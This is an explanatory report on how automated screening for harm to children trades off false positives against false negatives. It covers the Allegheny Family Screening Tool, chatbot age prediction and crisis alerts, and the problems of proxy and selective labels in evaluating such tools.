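# Error tradeoffs when automated systems screen for harm to children

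## How automated screening for harm to children works

Automated screening for harm to children uses software to search large numbers of reports, accounts or messages for those in which a child may be in danger. Child protection agencies in parts of the United States have used it since 2016 to help decide which families to investigate. Technology companies use it to estimate which of their users are minors, to notice when a young person writes about suicide, and to find images of sexual abuse. In most of these systems, software computes a score and produces a flag if the score is above a set level, called the threshold. A flag means that the case may involve harm, or that the user may be a minor, and needs a response.

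Screening systems make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a flag raised when there was no harm, or when a user flagged as a minor was an adult. A false negative is a case of harm, or a minor, that the system did not flag. No working system avoids both, and much of designing one is deciding how many of each to accept.

### One referral through a hotline

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh notices that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and says that nobody is home in the evenings. Pennsylvania law requires teachers to report suspected abuse, so the teacher calls ChildLine, the state's 24-hour hotline. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *How ChildLine Protects Children*, a specialist will ask for the child's name and age, the parents' address, what happened and where, and whether the child is in immediate danger. The teacher has to give a name, although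 a neighbor could make the same call anonymously. The call is a referral, a report to a child protection agency that a child may be abused or neglected.

State staff sort the referral by what it alleges. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate and see the child within 24 hours, or immediately if the child may need emergency custody, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). A referral about a hungry child with absent parents more likely belongs in the other category, which Pennsylvania calls general protective services and which consists mostly of neglect. The county may screen these referrals in, which sends them for investigation, or screen them out, which closes them without one. A call screener makes the recommendation and a supervisor reviews it. Agencies generally screen out a referral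 when it contains too little information to follow up or describes something that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, according to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020).

Once the county screens the referral in, an investigator visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, and may collect medical records. The law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor can open a case, which may bring monitoring by a social worker or voluntary or mandatory services. As a last resort, a court can order the child's removal at any point, even during the investigation. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) counted how often each step occurred in Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. The county screened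 in 44 percent of nearly 80,000 referrals in the discretionary category between 2010 and 2019, and 9 percent of the screened-in referrals led to the removal of at least one child within three months.

Other states follow the same sequence with local variations. Some offer lower-risk families an "alternative response," in which a caseworker assesses the family's needs without making a finding about whether abuse occurred. Nationally, agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the year to September 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to federal figures summarized in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a policy blog. Agencies judged about 16 percent of the children they investigated to be victims, and 167,730 children entered foster care, according to Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United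 States* (2026).

These national totals omit Pennsylvania's general protective services referrals, which the state does not send to the federal database. Child Welfare Monitor notes that Pennsylvania received 176,496 of these referrals in 2024, compared with 41,070 reports of abuse. The best-studied screening tool in the country helps sort this kind of referral.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

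That tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county began using in August 2016. Before then, screeners could look a family up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public agencies, but they had little time to read the records and little guidance on how to weigh them. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners working without the tool screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

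When a screener runs the AFST, it automatically collects records on everyone named in the referral: the child, other children in the home, parents, and the alleged perpetrator. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which used past child welfare involvement, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records, along with the allegation itself. Race is not an input. For each child, the model estimates the probability that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a recorded event used as a proxy for harm, although the county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm."

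The developers built that version from 45,801 records of children whose referrals the county had investigated between 2010 and 2014. They fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and kept the rest for testing. They began with 451 variables. A statistical method called LASSO, which discards variables that add little to the prediction, kept 126 and gave each a weight. The developers then ranked the predictions and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 means the top 5 percent. In the test data, about 55 percent of referrals with a child who scored 20 ended in placement outside the home within two years.

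The screener sees one number for the household, the highest score that any child received. Scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15 percent of children, but the rule for high scores applied to about 24 percent of referrals, because one high-scoring child is enough to trigger it for the whole household.

The next step depends on the county's default rules, which have changed over time. In the 2019 version, a score above 17 with a child aged 16 or younger in the referral set the decision to "screen in." A supervisor could still screen the referral out, but had to justify this override (a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation) in writing. A score below 11 produced a recommendation to screen out, provided every child was at least 12. By April 2024 the county had widened the low-risk rule to cover scores from 1 to 12 in households where every child was at least seven. For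 the hungry seven-year-old, who has no younger siblings and a score of 9, the screener would have seen the score and decided freely under the 2019 rules, but would have received a form already set to "screen out" under the 2024 rules.

Under either default, the screener sees a notice instead of the score. For scores between the two defaults, the screener sees the score on a colored bar and gets no recommendation. Staff can override the defaults. Supervisors and screeners accepted 61 percent of the automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Investigators never see the score. It also plays no part in reports of abuse as the law defines it, which the county must investigate. Those reports made up 21 percent of referrals in 2017, so screeners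 could use the score for the other 79 percent.

### Three kinds of filter for minors

AI companies face a different task because they screen users no one has reported. Age prediction uses behavior and account data to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, and the age the user gave. If the software flags a user as a likely minor, it automatically switches them to a restricted version of ChatGPT with less violent and sexual content. The user gets an email and a prompt, and an adult can undo the change by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company. A minor whom the software treats as an adult keeps the adult version and has little reason to complain.

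Crisis detection systems screen what young people write. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a system in which software picks out prompts that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find such signs, a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's receives a text, email or phone notification. The parent learns the nature of the concern and where to find help, but cannot read the conversation. A similar process applies to violent conversations, with an alert if the company bans the account. The system does not cover teenagers who have no linked parent. Other companies sell monitoring software to schools, where the alert may go to a counselor or an administrator.

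The third kind searches for sexual exploitation. For images already known to the authorities, software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and checks it against a list of known fingerprints. For new images, and for chats in which an adult may be grooming a child, a trained classifier estimates how likely the material is to be abusive. A moderator may review the flagged material before the company reports it, though practice varies. US law requires companies that become aware of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC makes the reports available to police. The user may first learn of the flag when the company closes the account or a police officer calls.

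### Counting the errors

The AFST's test results give a worked example with real numbers. Vaithianathan and colleagues published the share of referrals that the high-risk rule flagged, how many of those flags ended in a child's placement, and how many of all the placements had been flagged. The other figures can be calculated from these three. The results below are scaled to 1,000 referrals and treat removal within two years as the harm.

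| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 125 (false positives) | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 (false negatives) | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases in which harm is present, here 211 in 1,000, or 21 percent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, 113 of 211, or about 54 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, 664 of 789, or 84 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 113 of 238, or just under half. The same report's text gives slightly different values, with a precision of around 43 percent and a sensitivity of 55 percent. The developers tested the model only on families the county had investigated, so all of these referrals had already passed a human screener.

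People easily confuse specificity with precision, but the two can differ widely. In the table, the tool's specificity was 84 percent, meaning it left 84 percent of the harmless referrals unflagged, yet its precision was below 50 percent because more than half of its flags were false positives. Precision falls quickly as the harm gets rarer. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screened 1,000 cases of which only 10 involved harm, it would flag about 5 of those 10 and 156 of the other 990, so roughly one flag in thirty would be correct.

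### Why moving the threshold is a trade

Lowering a threshold can only add flags. Each added flag marks either a real case the system had missed, which removes a false negative, or a harmless case, which adds a false positive. Suppose the county extended the high-risk rule to the next 100 referrals down the ranking, and 25 of them were going to end in a removal. False negatives would fall from 98 to 73, and false positives would rise from 125 to 200. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. The number of false positives added for each false negative removed depends on how well the score ranks cases near the threshold, but changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error if the ranking stays the same.

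A better ranking can reduce both kinds of error. The developers tried four methods on the same records before settling on LASSO, and their published results include enough data to repeat the calculation for each method.

| Method | Flags per 1,000 referrals | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 234 | 151 | 128 |
| LASSO | 238 | 125 | 98 |
| Random forest | 251 | 132 | 92 |
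| XGBoost | 262 | 141 | 90 |

Replacing plain logistic regression, the baseline, with LASSO reduced false positives by 26 and false negatives by 30, with almost the same number of flags. A standard measure of ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. This was 64 percent for logistic regression and 76 percent for LASSO, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The last two methods, which combine many decision trees, also reached about 76 percent. They balanced the errors differently, catching a few more removals than LASSO but producing more false positives. The county chose LASSO, partly because a simple set of weights is easier to check and repair.

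New information can improve a signal even without a better algorithm. For example, an investigator can learn more by visiting a family's house, and a selfie can improve a guess about someone's age. Gathering this information burdens people, since the family has to let the investigator in and the adult has to hand over a photograph.

### Where the two fields differ

The AFST screens referrals, which are made only when somebody is worried enough to call. That helps explain why a fifth of the referrals in the test data ended in removal. Age prediction and the other filters run on ordinary accounts, most of which have given no cause for concern. They check so many accounts that even a small error rate produces many errors. A check with 99 percent specificity, run on ten million adults, would treat 100,000 of them as children. An agency that makes 80 decisions a day has far fewer errors to deal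 with.

The consequences also differ, though not neatly by field. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen mode loses access to some content until they pass an age check. When the county screens in a family, a caseworker comes to the home to ask questions, and in a small share of cases the family loses a child to foster care. If the agency confirms abuse or neglect, it may also enter the parent's name in a state registry that employers check when hiring for jobs with children. The consequences of a mistaken self-harm alert fall somewhere between these two and depend heavily on the parent who receives it. A mistaken report of sexual exploitation can bring the police, so its consequences are closer to those of child welfare hotline screening than to those of age prediction.

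The systems also differ in whether a trained person decides before anything happens. In Allegheny County, a screener and a supervisor review the case after it is scored and before anyone visits the family, and an investigator assesses it before any request goes to a court. Age prediction applies restrictions automatically and leaves the user to correct any mistake. People at OpenAI review crisis alerts, but they judge from what a teenager has typed and can't visit the home or call a teacher as an investigator can. A small team can also read only so many flagged conversations in a day, which limits how far the company can lower the threshold before alerts start arriving too late to help.

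## Deciding what counts as a correct flag

The worked example above counted a flag as correct if a court removed the child within two years. Under a different definition, the same flags would have different error rates. Allegheny County's Hello Baby program, for instance, uses a model to rank newborns by their chance of removal before age three, and offers its most intensive services to the top 5 percent. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) found that 19.9 percent of the flagged babies in their test data were later removed, and that these babies accounted for 54.1 percent of all removals. (The paper calls the first figure recall and the second precision, the reverse of the usual meaning.) Flagged children were also 5.54 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, accidents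 or maltreatment, which happened to 1.77 of every 1,000 children.

Those figures imply that about 8 in every 1,000 flagged children died or nearly died, so the flags have a precision below 1 percent for that harm, and a sensitivity of roughly 23 percent. If removal is the harm instead, their precision is 20 percent and their sensitivity is 54 percent.

Neither outcome is abuse or neglect itself, most of which happens in private and never enters a record. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for 2008 and 2009 that put physical abuse at 5.4 percent of Danish children and physical neglect at 3.0 percent. In the paper's own data for 2017, the authorities removed about 0.3 percent of all children after a referral. The gap suggests that removal records capture little of the harm, though many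 of the children they leave out could have been helped at home rather than removed. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, a systematic review of screening tools, gives false positive and false negative figures only for samples in which researchers could estimate how common maltreatment was.

### Four substitutes for harm

Developers therefore train and test their tools on a proxy outcome. Four are common in child welfare, and each depends on somebody's earlier decisions.

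| Proxy outcome | What it captures | What it misses | Whose decisions it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal to foster care | Danger serious enough to persuade a court | Harm that services can reduce at home; harm in families nobody investigated | Investigators and judges |
| Substantiated allegation | An official finding of abuse or neglect | Real harm that left too little evidence; families nobody investigated | Investigators and their supervisors |
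| Repeat referral | New concern about a family, even one the agency had screened out | Harm that nobody reports | Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbors |
| Hospital injury | Physical harm serious enough to need treatment | Most neglect and emotional abuse; untreated injuries | Parents who seek care and doctors who record the cause |

The first version of the AFST used two models. One predicted removal from the home, the other predicted repeat referral for children the county had screened out, and screeners saw whichever score was higher. The tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, dropped the second model from the next version. A high score on it could mean that a family was in a custody dispute and relatives kept calling about the same issue. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so the model tended to overrepresent Black children. When the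 developers compared the scores with hospital injuries, the second model added nothing to the first.

Substantiation has the opposite weakness of leaving out cases that may well be real. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, used it as the outcome for a model of children born in New Zealand. But a finding of "unsubstantiated" is weak evidence that a child is safe. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a study of US health insurance records, cites research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predicted later substantiated reports, fatal injuries and emergency visits. An evaluator who treated every unsubstantiated flag as a false positive would probably overcount false positives.

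The main advantage of hospital records is that they come from outside the agency, but they contain few cases that doctors have labeled as maltreatment. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) found a maltreatment-related code in 3.2 percent of 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Counting all injuries includes ordinary accidents and still misses much of the maltreatment. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70 percent of the children studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment.

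### The dispute over removal

Most of the argument concerns removal, the outcome that the AFST and several similar tools predict. The ACLU's Washington State affiliate objects that developers say these tools measure a child's risk of maltreatment, when most estimate how likely the agency is to take the child away. On this view, a family can score high because it resembles families the agency has separated before, whether or not those separations were justified. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the AFST, questions whether "accuracy" and "errors" have a clear meaning for a tool that predicts what the agency will do.

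A narrower objection is that removals, though they usually indicate danger, cover too few of the children at risk. Many of these children need a social worker's help but not a new home. A tool that predicts removals could steer screeners away from them, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The agency could also seem more hostile, because it would mainly visit families it was going to separate. In data from a child abuse hotline, they found that a model trained on removals did not identify all the cases that call workers treated as high risk.

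The designers reply that removal is a better measure than allegations or substantiation. Anyone can make an allegation, and the agency itself decides whether to substantiate it, but removal also involves a court, which is why Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues chose it for Hello Baby. Grimon and Mills, who studied a similar tool in Colorado, acknowledge in *Better Together?* (2026) that agencies have some discretion over foster care, but they call removal one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records.

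Both sides can be right, because a court order is stronger evidence than a phone call but still comes at the end of a process that the agency starts. The effect on error rates depends on whether the agency removes children from equally dangerous homes at equal rates. If it is quicker to remove children from families it already knows, a model will learn to rate those families as riskier, and a test on removal data will count the resulting flags as correct. Removal data alone can't show whether this is happening. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that a bias in the recorded outcome is invisible in observational data, although comparison with other outcomes can sometimes expose it.

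The ACLU also describes a feedback loop, in which the tool influences who loses a child and those losses are then treated as proof that the tool was right. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, answers that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't affect their decision to remove a child. But the score can still affect removals indirectly, because it influences which families are investigated, and children are normally removed only after an investigation. The loop can't have affected the test results for the 2019 version, though, because the developers stopped recording outcomes for that version on July 31, 2016, just before the county began using the tool. It is a concern for any version that the county trains or checks on later data.

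### Checking scores against hospital records

The AFST's developers linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use, to find out whether the score tracked anything beyond the agency's own behavior. They used odds ratios to compare children whose referrals met the high-risk rule with all the others. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds of an event were the same in both groups, and 1.73 means they were 73 percent higher in the high-risk group.

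| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer served as a placebo test because abuse doesn't cause it, so a score that measured danger at home shouldn't predict it. For all children together, the link between the score and cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the developers took this as support for the tool. But for children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was statistically significant and slightly higher than the one for injuries from abuse. This may be a fluke, since cancer is rare, but the score may also partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital visits.

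Among 47,305 children referred in the county between 2010 and 2016, 14.5 of every 100 with scores in the top 5 percent later had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 of every 100 in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100 for injuries from abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 per 100 for suicide and self-harm. The scores were not associated with cancer in this group.

These results are good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the tool mainly screens for neglect, which seldom leads to a recorded abuse injury. About 98 percent of the highest-scoring children had no such injury on record, but that doesn't mean 98 percent of those flags were wrong.

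Studies elsewhere have found the same pattern. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, self-harm and emergencies that earlier care could have prevented. Children with higher scores had higher values on the index, even among families whose scores the workers could not see. Their randomized trial also found fewer injury admissions among children whose scores were available to workers. In Denmark, Rosholm and colleagues found that 18.3 percent of the children removed after a referral in 2017 had a fracture that year, compared with 15.2 percent of other referred children and 11.5 percent of children nobody had referred. Rates of mental illness differed much more, at 22.5, 11.9 and 1.5 percent respectively.

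Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* that an agency is likely to step in when it considers a family high-risk, so the injuries in the hospital data are those that occurred despite its help. If the help works, the score will look less predictive than it is. The score can also look more predictive than it is, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for a problem the parents had ignored. Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each referral for this reason.

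### The outcomes nobody sees

Removal is also a flawed test of a screening tool because a referral can lead to removal only if it is investigated. The AFST's developers used only investigated referrals, setting aside the 36,410 of their 82,211 records (44 percent) that the county had screened out. Yet the finished tool scores both kinds of referral.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases got one. Medical researchers have called a version of this problem verification bias since the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how often a cheaper test misses the disease in everyone else. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems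 when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the central difficulty as judging a new system on data the old one produced.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals, investigates 500 and screens out the other 500. Investigators find serious harm in 100 of the cases they investigate. A new tool, tested on those same 500 cases, flags 150, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones, so the evaluator reports a sensitivity of 60 percent. Suppose also that 40 of the 500 screened-out children were suffering serious harm that nobody discovered. Their families had little history in county records, so the tool would have flagged only 10 of the 40, along with 20 of the other 460 screened-out children.

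| | Investigated referrals only | All 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, flagged | 60 | 70 |
| Harm, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 70 |
| No harm, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 110 |
| No harm, not flagged | 310 | 750 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| Specificity | 78% | 87% |
| Precision | 40% | 39% |

The naive evaluation makes the tool look better at finding harm than it is, and worse at leaving harmless families alone. With different numbers, the errors would have gone in other directions, and the evaluator can't tell the direction from the 500 investigated cases. Treating every screened-out child as unharmed doesn't help, because it would count the tool's 10 correct flags in this group as false positives and its 30 misses as correct decisions.

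Investigated cases can also mislead evaluators, because an investigation may prevent the harm that the tool predicted. Suppose that in 20 of the 90 apparent false positives, a social worker's visit prevented harm by getting a parent treated for addiction. The records show a flag and no harm, so the evaluator counts each case as an error. If a flag is correct when the child would have been harmed without a visit, those 20 flags were correct, and the precision among investigated families was 80 in 150, or 53 percent.

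It is unclear how badly this distorts the evaluation of a real tool. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) used real hotline data to compare a model that predicts removals with one that predicts screeners' decisions. The removal model also tended to give a low risk to cases that screeners were confident in closing. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it could mean either that both were right or that both missed the same children.

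### Filling in the missing outcomes

One remedy is to estimate what would have happened under the other decision. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline to estimate each family's risk if the county did not investigate. They used a repeat referral within six months as the outcome because the county observes removal only for families under investigation.

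Their method combines two models. One learns from screened-out families to predict a repeat referral. The other estimates each family's chance of a screen-out, which determines how much weight its outcome gets. Suppose four similar referrals each had a one in four chance of a screen-out, and the first model gives each a risk of 0.3. The county screened out one of the four, and somebody referred that family again. For the three investigated families, the estimate stays at 0.3. For the fourth, it is 0.3 plus the model's error of 0.7 divided by 0.25, or 3.1. A risk of 3.1 is meaningless for a single family, but the average over all four is 1.0, because the weighting uses the one observed outcome to represent all four families. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because, with enough data, it will be correct if either model is.

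An ordinary model trained on all the calls scored better on recorded outcomes than a counterfactual model, which was trained to predict risk without an investigation, but it scored worse on the corrected estimates. The ordinary model had learned that certain kinds of families were seldom reported to the hotline again, but it did not account for the reason, which was often that the county had investigated and helped them. If each model had chosen half of all referrals for investigation, the counterfactual model would have included 73 percent of the children whom the county later placed in foster care, and the ordinary model about 50 percent, no more than a random choice would have. These figures do not estimate the AFST's own errors, because the AFST learns only from investigated families and predicts a different outcome.

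But the method relies on repeat referrals, the outcome that the AFST's developers abandoned because it reflected custody disputes and racially uneven reporting. It also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues had the type of allegation and the workers' ratings of danger, so the assumption may be roughly true in their data, but a screener also hears what the caller says. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that such corrections may fail when decision-makers use unrecorded "soft information". In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend the approach to a tool being moved to a new place, and note that nobody can test this assumption directly with the available data.

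Reweighting cannot help with a type of referral that screeners always close, because none of those families were investigated and there is nothing to compare. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the screeners' decision as correct where screeners consistently agree, but recognize that this would also teach a model any prejudice the screeners share.

Random audits need fewer assumptions. In the example above, the tool left 820 referrals unflagged, and 70 of them involved harm. If the county picked 200 of the 820 at random and investigated them thoroughly, it would expect to find about 17 harmful cases, which it could scale up to an estimate of about 70. Audits raise an ethical objection because they send investigators to families that neither the tool nor a screener had selected for a visit. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, screened-out families often never learn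 that anyone reported them. A county could start by reading records more closely or calling the child's school, but the answer would be less certain.

The third remedy is to collect outcomes from a source that also covers unflagged children. The hospital comparison in Pittsburgh did this by including children the county had screened out. *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)* shows how much this can change the count. Emergency departments screened 24,963 children, and a panel identified 102 as maltreated. Adding children who had screened negative but were reported to a child protection agency raised the number to 209. Because the screening had missed all 107 of the added children, its sensitivity under this wider definition was at most 49 percent, even if it had caught all of the first 102.

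### Labels for age checks and crisis alerts

Filters for minors have the same problems, usually with less outside information to correct them. The easiest label to get for an age check is the age users gave when they signed up, but it is least reliable for the users the check is meant to find. Suppose 1,000 account holders said they were adults and 100 of them are children. An age check flags 60 accounts, 40 belonging to children and 20 to adults. Measured against stated age, all 60 flags are false positives, although 40 are correct. The 60 children the check missed count as correct results because the check's result matches their stated age. A model trained on these labels also learns to classify the online behavior of children who lied about their age as adult behavior.

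Identity checks give better labels, but only for the users who complete them. When an adult proves their age to leave ChatGPT's teen mode, OpenAI learns of a false positive. A flagged user who doesn't appeal may be a minor, or an adult who doesn't want to submit a selfie. Minors the system misses don't appeal, so to count them, a company would need to establish the ages of a random sample of unflagged users by some other means.

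The obvious label for a crisis alert is a clinician's judgment of the conversation. The clinician can say whether a message reads like an emergency, but that doesn't establish whether the teenager was in danger. Some teenagers in danger write nothing alarming, and others write alarming things as fiction or as a joke. Neurologists face a similar difficulty with patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Some of these patients die after doctors withdraw treatment, so nobody learns whether they would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary error rates for cases where the outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and treats those guesses as imperfect. A company could likewise report its crisis alert results separately for cases in which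 a parent or a hospital later confirmed what happened and cases that rest only on a clinician's reading.

The first group would probably be small and come almost entirely from flagged conversations. Allegheny County can look up what later happened to a child whose referral it closed if the child is referred to the hotline again or goes to a hospital whose records the county can link. A chatbot company has no such link, so if a teenager comes to harm after a conversation that the software did not flag, the company may see only that the account is no longer being used.

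Clinicians could estimate how often the software misses messages they would have escalated by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. But emergencies are rare, so the sample would have to be very large. If clinicians read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, ten million unflagged conversations would include about 10,000 missed emergencies. Even a sample of 3,000 would also require strangers to read the private messages of thousands of people, many of them children.

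## Weighing a missed child against a false alarm

An agency that knows how many errors of each kind a tool makes still has to decide how much each kind matters. It can state that judgment as a ratio, the number of false positives it considers as bad as one false negative. The ratio can change which tool looks best. The table below shows this for three of the methods that the AFST's developers compared. Each total is the false positives per 1,000 referrals plus the false negatives multiplied by the ratio, so a lower total is better.

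| Cost ratio | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 224 | 231 |
| 2 | 321 | 316 | 321 |
| 5 | 615 | 592 | 591 |

LASSO has the lowest total at a ratio of 1, random forest at 2, and XGBoost at 5. The gaps are small, and chance may explain some of them. More data would make the totals more precise, but somebody would still have to choose the ratio, and that choice depends on what each error does to people.

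### What a missed case costs

A child known as B.B. was born in Washington State in 2022 and died of fentanyl poisoning in March 2023. The state's child welfare department had received 30 reports about the family since 2014, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child welfare and community norms*. Cases like this show that a missed child can die, but not how often children are missed. To measure how often, researchers have to follow all the children an agency heard about, including those who came to no harm.

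In *Do "Accidents" Happen?*, Hornstein (2010) linked birth, child protection and death records for 4.3 million children born in California between 1999 and 2006. Children whose reports the agency had screened out died of injuries before age five at 2.49 times the rate of unreported children with similar characteristics at birth, such as the mother's age and education. Hornstein, who later helped design the AFST and now publishes as Putnam-Hornstein, concluded that agencies were wrong to assume these children faced no more danger than their peers.

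An investigation might not have saved them. Children died at 2.27 times the rate of similar unreported children when investigators had judged the allegation unfounded, and at 2.05 times the rate when investigators could reach no conclusion. Chance could explain the difference between either figure and 2.49. Perhaps the cases screeners closed were just as dangerous as many of those they sent on, or perhaps a visit that ends without a finding does little to protect a child. A false negative accounts for only the harm that acting on a flag would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the child suffered.

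The danger also varied with the allegation. Children with an earlier report of physical abuse died of intentional injuries at 38 times the rate of similar unreported children. For children reported for neglect, the rate was 3 times as high. Still, fewer than 1 percent of the reported children died during the study, according to Youth Today, a trade newspaper. It also reported that one-third of the 381 children who died of intentional injuries had an earlier report. The other two-thirds had none, so no hotline tool could have flagged them.

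Most misses lead to further abuse or neglect rather than death. Grimon and Mills calculated that most children whom California agencies confirmed as victims for the first time between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. That figure covers only confirmed victims, so it doesn't mean that most decisions not to investigate were mistakes, and some of the abuse may have started after the first report. The damage can last into adulthood. In *Child Welfare Involvement and Intergenerational Poverty*, Thomas, Berger and colleagues cite Zielinski's (2009) finding that adults who had suffered several types of maltreatment were three times as likely as others to live in poverty. Maltreated children often grow up poor, though, so maltreatment may not account for the whole difference.

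### What an investigation costs

Few investigations lead to a removal, so for most families a false positive means only an investigation. Estimates that De La Sablonnière-Griffin summarizes suggest that 37.4 percent of American children undergo at least one investigation before they turn 18, while 12.5 percent ever have a confirmed case. About two-thirds of investigated children therefore never have a confirmed case, although some of them were probably in danger. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) puts the share of African American children investigated at more than half.

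Investigations can frighten families. A mother named Adaline told Human Rights Watch that after investigators' visits, her youngest child screamed at the sight of anyone with a badge. The agency made Adaline take a drug test. It found THC because she had replaced a prescription opioid with medical marijuana, and investigators said this left her unable to care for her children around the clock. *The Hidden Pain of Family Policing* (2025), a law review article, argues that the law gives no weight to what parents suffer in these proceedings, even though a child's well-being depends heavily on the parents' well-being.

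Measured effects on parents are more mixed. Grimon (2026), in *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents*, compared mothers whose investigators differed in how readily they intervened. Interventions increased mothers' use of mental health and addiction treatment for a year, even when nobody had ordered it, and left their earnings and employment unchanged. The mothers may have received help they had long needed, or the intervention itself may have distressed them. In borderline cases, an intervention could also keep a family involved with social services for years.

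The best evidence suggests that borderline investigations do children more good than harm, at least at first. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below a threshold above which investigation is the default. Families this close to the threshold should be nearly alike, so any difference in their outcomes is probably an effect of the default. In the following two months, the children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, apparently because investigators had found evidence of crimes. These results are averages, so families with nothing to find may bear the fear and disruption of an investigation while other children get the protection.

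Investigations also use staff time that other children need. In Grimon and Mills' randomized trial, workers who could see a risk score investigated about as many families as workers who couldn't, but the children in their cases had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The gain came from choosing different families to visit. So visiting the wrong family can leave another child to be injured, in addition to any effect on the family visited.

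### Removing children at the margin

The effects of foster care are harder to measure. Former foster children do worse than other adults in many ways, but agencies remove the children they consider most in danger, who might have done badly anyway. Three studies use chance to get around this problem.

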